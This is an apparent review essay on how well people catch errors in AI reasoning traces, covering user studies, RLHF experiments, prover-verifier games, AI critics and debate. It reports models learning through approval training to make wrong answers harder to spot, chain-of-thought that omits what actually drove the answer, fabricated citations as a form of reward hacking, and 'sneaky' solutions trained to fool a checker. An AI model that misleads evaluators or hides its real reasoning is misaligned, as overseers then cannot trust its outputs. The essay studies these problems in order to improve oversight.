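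Readers located the error in 21 of the 24 flawed traces with plain steps, or 88%. The paper's localisation rate of 95.5% counts only the 22 traces in which readers named a step.

People's preferences were a poor guide to how well they did. The format with a plan was the most popular overall, but readers located only 12 of its 24 errors, compared with 21 of 24 for plain steps. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose the series of smaller questions and 10 chose plain steps. Readers raised false alarms about 21% of the sound traces with smaller questions (five traces), 19% of those with a plan (five) and 7.7% of those with plain steps (two). With so few false alarms, the difference could easily be luck, so the gap in errors located is better evidence.

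Detection was high in every format, perhaps because each reader saw the same problem six times. Someone who reads that a product is 54 in one trace and 45 in another knows that one of them is wrong, and can find the error by comparing traces instead of checking the reasoning. A person reviewing a single trace can't do this. Six judgements from one person about the same problem also provide less evidence than six independent judgements would. The mixture of errors differed between formats too, because for the factual questions the researchers planted errors only in the template format and the format with smaller questions.

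The two studies seem to disagree about whether structure helps, but they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues displayed one solution in four ways, so a better layout could make the steps easier to follow without adding claims to check. In the other study, the format changed what the model wrote. A trace with a plan includes both the plan and the steps that carry it out, so readers have more text to doubt and an error can appear in both parts. A reader who marks the second appearance has noticed the right problem but gets no credit for locating it. The formats also differed in wording and level of detail, so the plan itself may not have caused the difference in results.

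Together, the results favour displaying a plain argument more clearly over asking the model for a more elaborate one, but they are weak evidence for any particular design. The rates at which readers located the error in plain text are not comparable between the two studies, because only one group of readers could compare versions of the same problem.

Even readers who found the faulty step often mislabeled the error. Across all six formats in the study by Lim and colleagues, they chose the right type in only 43 of 109 cases. With plain steps, they did so in 10 of 21. Some may have understood the problem but been unsure which label applied, since a false number in a calculation can look like either bad arithmetic or a wrong assumption.

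### When the conclusion contradicts the steps

Some errors should be visible without checking any calculation. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare to judge 15 short answers to critical-thinking questions. GPT-5 had written a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each question. In seven of the answers, the researchers changed the conclusion but not the steps, so the two no longer agreed.

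Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the flawed answers when these were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. They also rejected 19% to 29% of the correct answers. For short answers, they were slightly more likely to reject a correct one than a flawed one.

The evidence that medium length helps is weak. Even the longest answer had only 150 words, and the seven flawed answers were spread over three length groups. The result could simply reflect one or two of the easiest answers happening to be of medium length. The confidence intervals are also wide, at 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones.

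The low detection rate is harder to dismiss, and it resembles the results for contradictory texts. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others may have noticed the switch and still called the response correct because they were mainly judging the analysis, which was sound. Separate questions about the steps and the conclusion would have shown whether they did.

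In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 68 people, planting flaws in the steps of an AI system's reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The system correctly answered no, but the flawed version of its reasoning placed Miami in California. Across the experiment, people accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed.

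Anyone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer despite the bad reasoning, so the 86% does not measure how often people missed errors. The effect of a single closing sentence about the system's confidence in its reasoning is more worrying. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt. This 12-percentage-point gap is larger than the 8-point effect of the planted flaw, although the sentence gave no evidence about the question.

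### Do traces help people judge difficult answers?

A trace might be most useful to someone who can't solve the problem but can follow a solution. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones.

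Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw some form of explanation. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
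| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

In the paper's table, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was about 60%, the same as for people who saw arguments both for and against the answer. The two groups differed mainly in response bias, as people who saw the trace were more willing to accept any answer than those who saw both arguments. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the arguments for and against help people tell the difference.

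All five groups did poorly, and the differences between them are uncertain. The standard error of each d′ is nearly 0.2, even before accounting for each person having judged eight answers. The clearest warning is that, in the researchers' analysis, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high when people saw an argument only for that answer as when they saw arguments on both sides.

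The arguments against an answer may have been less useful than they sound. A model wrote them on request for right and wrong answers alike, without having to find a real mistake. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the objections are that a rule "might be misapplied" or that an integration could go wrong. A reader learns what kinds of error are possible but not whether any of them occurred. (The next sections but one cover critiques and debates, which aim to direct a judge to an actual error.)

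Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a full trace helpful, and only 36% of the time when they did not. But their verdicts were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). People chose which traces to call helpful, so these figures don't show that confusing traces improve judgement.

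*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) provides better evidence that explanations can increase trust indiscriminately. In the study, people relied more on an AI system's predictions when they also read an explanation. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, and their decisions became no more accurate on average. They read explanations of predictions rather than step-by-step solutions, so they may have had less to check.

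### Solving problems with a trace in view

In ordinary use, people often read a trace to help them solve a problem rather than to grade the model. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people answer ten logic questions like those in the US law school admission test, with help from an AI system. They chose questions on which their models got five right, so participants had to overrule some wrong answers to do well.

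| What people saw | Average score out of 10 | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 |
| Full trace, then the answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 |
| Summary with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 |

All three groups scored higher than they would have by copying the model, but none benefited from seeing its reasoning. People with the full trace did worst and overestimated their scores the most, by about 2.4 points. In every group, people's estimates of their scores correlated only weakly with their actual scores (about 0.1), so, like readers with an illusion of knowing, they had little sense of what they had missed.

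The full trace may not have caused the lower scores. The full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 shows only summaries of its reasoning. The two models were equally accurate on the chosen questions, but one could have written more clearly or persuasively than the other. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The answer-only and summary groups both used GPT-5, so comparing them is fairer. Their scores were nearly identical, but people who saw summaries trusted the system somewhat more, rating it 3.83 on a five-point scale compared with 3.61.

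People used the same trace in different ways. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had worked, about 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group described mostly taking the model's answers. In the full-trace group, 21% said they had formed their own answer and compared it with the model's, as did 29% of the summary group. The researchers recommend that systems ask users for their own reasoning before showing the model's, but they did not test this.

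People's descriptions of their own habits may not show who is careful. Participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. Mathematicians' descriptions of how they read proofs were also unreliable.

Requiring readers to write something down may work better than asking them to be careful. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students chose which AI suggestions to accept for a piece of writing. They accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions when they only had to choose, but 41% when they had to justify each decision in writing. Their acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall significantly, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just rejecting more.

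This is encouraging because several of the remedies described earlier may only have made people more willing to object. But the suggestions were about writing, where a student can judge each one separately. In a reasoning trace, a step may be wrong only because of something several lines earlier. A reader could also copy the model's reason for a step into the justification without checking it.

### Grading proofs written by AI models

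Longer mathematical work shows better what expert review involves. For the Open Proof Corpus and IMProofBench, both published in 2025, people with mathematical training graded proofs written by AI models. They agreed more about the final result than about the kind of error. The annotators of the physics solutions described earlier likewise agreed more often on whether there was an error than on where it was.

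Graders can agree on the result and still miss errors. These proofs contain the models' own mistakes, so there is no list of planted errors to check the graders against, and two graders who overlook the same gap will agree that the proof is correct. Graders can also find the same error but classify it differently. If a proof uses a theorem without checking that its conditions hold, one grader may call this a missing justification and another a misused theorem.

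Experts may agree that a proof fails but disagree about which steps are wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust the theorem needs only a reliable verdict on the proof, but a developer who wants to train a model on the location of its mistakes needs reliable labels for individual steps.

### A sound trace may not explain the answer

If a reader checks every step of a trace and finds no error, the trace gives good reason to believe the answer. But it may not describe the computation inside the model that produced the answer.

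Fernandes and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Miles Turpin and three others show that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong. They justified the choice with arguments about the question and did not mention the pattern in the examples. A reader who saw only that reasoning could look for bad steps but could not see that the pattern had influenced the answer.

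The gap matters less if the reader only wants to know whether an answer is true, because a valid trace, like a valid proof, establishes its conclusion however the author or model reached it. But people also use traces to predict what a model will do next or to find out why it acted as it did, and a trace with no logical errors can still mislead them. If a model recommends a loan applicant because of their postcode and writes a sensible argument about their income, the argument may be sound for this applicant but doesn't show how the model will treat the next one.

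A model can also reach a right answer despite a mistake in its written working. Palod and colleagues cite research that found the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

Users often see a summary instead of the full trace. The summary could leave out a bad step, repair it or introduce a new one, so a reader who finds no error in the summary has not checked the trace itself.

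### Long traces, rare errors and expert subjects

The experiments that measured localisation used traces of about four to seven steps. Participants in two other studies read full traces from reasoning models, but they judged answers or solved problems rather than identifying a bad step. A longer trace gives a reader more chances to lose track of an earlier claim and more sound steps to object to. In the study by Lim and colleagues, readers wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound traces with plain steps, or roughly 2% per step. As calculated earlier, at that rate most sound fifty-step arguments would draw at least one mistaken objection. The estimate is rough because it is based on two false alarms.

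Errors were also far more common in these studies than they would be in a reliable model's work. Nine out of ten solutions were flawed in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, about 43% in the study of six formats, and half in the entrance-exam study. If readers flagged 92% of flawed traces and 7.7% of sound ones, as they did with plain steps, but only 2% of traces contained errors, only about one flag in five would be correct. Even that estimate assumes that readers would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, which the prevalence effect makes doubtful.

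The remaining gap is that none of these user studies asked specialists to find a single bad step in a long, mostly sound trace from their own field. University students can easily recognise an error in grade-school arithmetic, and the high-school graduates could seldom solve the exam problems they were judging. Real reviewers of advanced work are somewhere in between. They know the field but may not know the particular result, and they have to decide which steps to spend an hour checking.

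## Errors that survive because readers miss them

In most of the experiments on reasoning traces, researchers chose the errors. In a widely used AI system, training affects which errors appear, because developers train such systems partly on what people approve of. If an evaluator catches an error during training, the model loses reward and becomes less likely to write something similar, but if the evaluator misses it, the model gets the same reward as for a correct answer. Many of the errors that remain are therefore ones that earlier readers missed.

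### How selection makes errors harder to find

Suppose a model gives 100 flawed answers. Eighty contain an obvious error, which a reader catches 90% of the time, and 20 contain a subtle one, which the same reader catches 20% of the time. The reader catches 72 + 4 = 76 and approves the other 24, 16 of which contain subtle errors. The table shows what happens when more readers of the same skill check the remaining flawed answers.

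| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share the next reader catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 80 | 20 | 76% |
| After one reader | 8 | 16 | 43% |
| After two readers | 0.8 | 12.8 | 24% |

A researcher who planted errors in their original proportions would report a hit rate of 76%, which is far higher than the hit rate for errors the first reader missed.

The effect depends on readers finding the same errors hard, as they seemed to with the contradictions in the stem-cell article. If each reader had a 76% chance of catching any given error, a second reader would catch 76% of the errors the first had missed.

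Training differs from this kind of filtering because it changes what the model writes next, and it can do so in two ways. It might leave the model with 100 flawed answers but change the mixture to one third obvious and two thirds subtle. Readers would then approve about 57 flawed answers instead of 24, so approval would rise although the model was no more accurate. Or it might teach the model to avoid 70 of the 80 obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. Thirty flawed answers would remain, and readers would approve 17 of them. The hit rate falls to 43% in both cases, but readers approve more flawed answers only in the first. A falling hit rate is therefore a problem only if the number of errors doesn't fall enough to offset it.

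### Training on human approval

The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two small models, now long out of date. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program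 and could run their own tests. None of the participants knew whether the work they were judging came from before or after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This imitated human checking well, since people's verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

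| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

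People had probably become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve answers in general. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the rises in approval and in wrong verdicts imply that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. With the programs, for instance, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4. A general willingness to approve would have increased approvals of right answers too.

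Wen and colleagues found that evaluators put in as much effort after the models were trained with RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds instead of 540). The wrong answers, however, had changed as the selection argument predicts. Before RLHF, arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves, and wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Both signs were much less common afterwards. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, people approved wrong answers far less often than when the reward imitated human judgement.

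### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The training software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and another AI model estimated that this removed the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded good.

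Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preferences setting, one of the three. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference.

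Wen's team replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated real evaluators, who don't have time to check a long article. The second point is partly right, because even evaluators who had the passage couldn't read 5,000 tokens in three minutes and could only search it. But they could sometimes find the answer by searching, which a reward model can't do without the passage.

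The critics' case is weaker for the programs. The software cut off about a third of the programs' problem descriptions, but the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

Given the critique, the 2024 results are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they still show what can happen when a reward depends on how good an answer sounds and the model has little chance of being right. When the model could find the right answer, it improved mostly by finding it, as in the second version of the worked example. However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Their model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people find those errors harder to catch than the ones it made before training.

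Other evidence supports a milder version of the claim. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Larger models and those refined with instructions or human feedback were right more often. But while early models often avoided questions they could not answer, later ones much more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. Human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of human approval, because developers changed several things at once.

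Fabricated references, like those in the court filings described earlier, show how selection can preserve an error that is easy to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people who rate answers can't tell whether an answer is really sourced unless they look up the source, which they rarely do. The paper reports a mild form of the problem in publicly released models. Since these errors survive because evaluators don't check, giving them the time and tools to look things up should help more than finding cleverer evaluators.

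*RLHS* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to ask people for feedback with the benefit of hindsight instead of right after they read an answer. This should work for advice whose results become apparent, such as which product to buy. It would help less with a gap in a proof, which may have no visible consequence for years.

### Training solutions to be easy to check

If rewarding approval can make errors harder to find, developers might instead reward solutions in which errors are easy to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

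OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model first trained only to get the right answer. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging these solutions as in judging those from a less heavily trained model. Nobody had rewarded the model for fooling people. Its solutions could become unreadable because nobody had to read them during training.

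The alternative added a checker, a model trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the larger model. In each round, the team first trained the checker to predict whether solutions were correct. They then trained the larger model in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the checker and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The checker trained on both kinds of solution in the next round, so the same mistake was less likely to fool it again.

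Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, about half of them correct. Participants had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Across almost 16,000 verdicts, people were faster and more accurate on helpful solutions from later rounds of training. They judged helpful solutions from the end of training about as accurately as those of the original model, which solved considerably fewer problems. The researchers were surprised that what helped a small checker also helped people.

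People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, but this result comes from a flawed pilot. Only ten people took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Tiredness could have caused some of the decline, while practice would have made it look smaller.

The 45-second limit also affects the main result, because a long solution is hard to judge in that time even if every line is clear. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of confusing reasoning from the effect of length. People also did not have to name the wrong step.

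Making solutions easier to check reduced the model's accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful model solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the other.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem however works best, and the other rewrites the solution to be easy to check, keeping the same answer. With small models, the pair solved 56.9% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original method. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people, so it is unknown whether readers would find errors in them more easily.

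Training of this kind needs problems with known answers, so that the checker can learn from its mistakes. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for convincing the checker, whether or not it was right, its accuracy could fall below 20%. (The next section describes a related risk, that AI debaters learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.)

Developers now report how readable their models' reasoning is, but these reports don't measure how easily people find errors in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 4 for whether a person with the user's language skills could follow a trace unaided, and notes that Google DeepMind already reports something similar. The score uses traces from tasks that the model solved, so a high score shows that people can follow successful reasoning but is little evidence that they would notice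 an error.

### Are planted errors easier or harder than natural ones?

There is a reasonable case that planted errors are too hard to spot, contrary to the selection argument, because a planted error usually sits alone in competent text. Someone who makes a genuine mistake is often confused about the subject, and the confusion shows elsewhere, as it did in the student proof "Errors Galore". A reader who notices one odd line then has a reason to examine the rest.

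Spreadsheet results suggest that people may detect planted and natural errors at similar rates. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) asked students to inspect spreadsheets containing natural errors made by other students. The inspectors did about as well as people in earlier studies with planted errors, who typically found 50% to 80%. Some auditing programs had flagged around 80% of the planted errors in an earlier test, but the two that Aurigemma and Panko tried were almost useless on natural ones. The programs and spreadsheets differed between studies, so neither comparison is exact.

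Automatic checks on AI-written database queries also caught planted errors more easily than natural ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the checks stopped between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The figures for planted errors are somewhat inflated because the checks also stopped over a third of the correct answers. The researchers planted the particular faults that the software looks for, so human readers might not show the same gap.

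Both sides of the argument could be right about different errors. In the prover-verifier experiment, the sneaky solutions had several blatant mistakes early in training but later had one local flaw in mostly sound reasoning, like an argument with a planted error. If approval training has a similar effect, planted errors may be harder to spot than the mistakes of a confused student or an early model, but no harder than those of a model whose obvious mistakes evaluators have already removed.

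Researchers could settle the question by giving the same readers three sets of arguments on the same subject: one with planted errors, one with natural errors, and one with natural errors that a previous group of similar readers had missed. The sets should match in length and in the kind and importance of their errors, and should include some sound arguments so that researchers can count false alarms. Readers would have to name the faulty step. To test whether signs of confusion in an argument help readers find its main error, researchers could also correct everything except that error in some of the natural arguments and see whether readers then miss it more often.

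The natural errors would need an answer key that does not depend on ordinary readers. If researchers collect only errors that somebody has already noticed, they leave out the ones that are hardest to spot, and natural errors will look easier to spot than they are. In mathematics, a proof assistant could help find the missed errors. In medicine or law, experts would have to check every step without a time limit, and they might still miss some.

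## Judging with a critic: written critiques and debate

An error that readers keep missing may be easy to see once somebody points to it. To find the false rule in the argument about multiples of 24, a reader has to examine six steps and think of a counterexample. If a critic writes "step 5 fails for 12", the reader only has to divide 12 by 4, 6 and 24. This note is a critique, a written claim that a particular part of an argument is wrong, given to help a judge, which can be a person or an AI system.

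A critique saves a judge the most work when one fault is enough to make an answer wrong. Suppose someone proposes a solution to a puzzle with 1,000 conditions. A judge has to check all 1,000 to confirm the solution, but can reject it by checking only the one that a critic says it breaks. But a juror who doesn't know what a confound is will learn little from a critic who says that a study has one.

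A critique therefore helps only if the critic finds the flaw and the judge can tell valid objections from false ones. (The next section covers long arguments in which even the critic can't find the flaw.) Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 80% of flawed arguments, says nothing about the rest, and raises a false objection to half of all sound arguments. A judge who relies entirely on this critic and accepts 90% of valid objections and 20% of false ones will flag 72% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones, for a d′ of about 1.9. If the judge accepts 90% of false objections too, the hit rate stays at 72%, but the judge flags 45% of sound arguments and d′ falls to 0.7.

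### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. One summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the setting was a video game, which a reader could confirm from the words "Minecraft Steve" in the story.

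Evaluators found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and evaluators with critiques found the planted flaws 50% more often. Evaluators with critiques took most of the flaws they reported directly from the model. The flaws they took from it were about as many as unaided evaluators found in total, so they must have found only about half as many themselves. They may have searched less, or the model may already have listed what they would have found.

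The models were also better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, and larger models did not clearly close the gap. People who detect an error but can't locate it have a similar problem.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors were supposed to use only bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the programs for about 50 minutes each. Both ChatGPT and a specially trained critic, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers thought the main reason was that the reviewers wrote fewer comments, and that their lack of knowledge or the difficulty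 of the bugs was secondary.

People in the study found the inserted bugs harder to spot than the natural ones, but the natural ones were all bugs that an earlier evaluator had noticed. This is the selection problem from the previous section, and here it makes natural errors look easy to spot.

Contractors who had a description of the known bug scored each critique by judging whether it mentioned that bug. They agreed with one another less when they had no description, which suggests that even professional programmers can find it hard to tell whether a criticism is right.

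The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited the model's critique instead of writing their own often deleted comments and less often added any. These teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, so people could reject at least some false criticisms.

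Much stronger models have since replaced the critics in both studies, so the studies are now better evidence of how people use critiques than of how good critics are. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that the tasks were relatively simple and that testing critics in harder fields requires flawed solutions in which experts have confirmed where the error is.

In a later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, whereas the model in the entrance-exam study wrote objections to both right and wrong answers. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

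The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critiques. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This closely resembles automation bias.

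Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs also used the most capable models. But the result fits the conditions for a useful critique. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rounds of argument.

### How debate and consultancy work

A critic has no particular reason to be honest unless something rewards honesty. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to create that incentive in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped it would let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A typical version has four stages:

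1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two AI systems each argue for a different answer, which researchers usually assign to them.
3. Each system sees the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge chooses an answer. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets the reward.

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A debater who claims that every multiple of 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24 can expect the opponent to answer "12", which is a multiple of both but not of 24, and has no equally simple reply. If judges usually recognise such refutations, debaters will do best by telling the truth. The 2018 proposal was mostly theoretical. Its only experiment used simple images, and tests with human judges and ordinary language were left for later.

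Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions before choosing. About half the time, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer. Consultancy imitates ordinary training on human approval, in which a model learns to satisfy an evaluator and nobody argues against it.

Consultancy is easy to beat, however, because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts them will be right only half the time. In one experiment that Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it could not have been right more than 60% of the time. If consultants instead chose their own answers and were right 80% of the time, a judge who always trusted them would be too. A more useful test is whether judges do better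 with a debate than with no help.

### Debates about texts the judge has not read

The first tests with people found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Skilled writers argued for a right answer and a wrong one, citing supporting quotations. Judges did not have the roughly 20 minutes needed to read the text, and they did no better with the arguments than without them.

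Bowman, one of the researchers, wrote in a forum post, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), that the arguments had not helped because one of the two was usually quite misleading and judges could not reliably tell which in the time they had. People with no time limit and no arguments get about 90% of these questions right. The team then added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

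Two later experiments with the same kind of question had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could see the text and judges who could not. The judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and said consultancies felt considerably harder to judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges of these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 60%, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*.

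The later debates were longer, but the hidden text is probably the more important difference. The debaters could quote passages the judge could not otherwise see, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. Debate could therefore help by supplying missing evidence, without making judges better at finding faults in reasoning. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no hidden information, AI judges did little better with debate than when answering alone. Someone checking a proof or a reasoning trace is usually in that position, because all the steps are on the page.

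Debaters also have to explain why they believe something. Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about stories, replied to Bowman that human debaters often did not know why they thought a text implied something. An honest debater may therefore be right but unable to cite evidence.

In most of these experiments, the judges had no strong opinion beforehand, but Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) used controversial claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with some judges who held mainstream beliefs and others who were sceptical. Debate helped people judge the claims more accurately, though the improvement was smaller than in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used less familiar topics.

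### Two human studies from October 2026

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs, so when one group was too large, they dropped some of its members at random. The main debate experiment had 47 people who started with the true belief and 45 with the false one. The consultancy experiment was less balanced, with 48 and 32.

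Participants then chose between two more specific statements, and chose again after either reading a three-round debate or taking part in a consultancy. In two other experiments, people also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others, so their individual answers can be added to the comparison. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

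| What people did before answering again | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate (main experiment) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, with a human discussion to follow | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, with an AI discussion to follow | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

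The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%. Because people started below 50%, guessing again would also have tended to raise their accuracy, but that can't explain most of the gain. Random second guesses would have produced about 14 corrections for every ten new mistakes, whereas the debates produced 19 corrections and four new mistakes.

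The three debate groups together are better evidence because their combined result is less likely to be due to chance. Among these 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with a confidence interval of about 53% to 64% for the second figure. The average benefit was about ten percentage points instead of 16.

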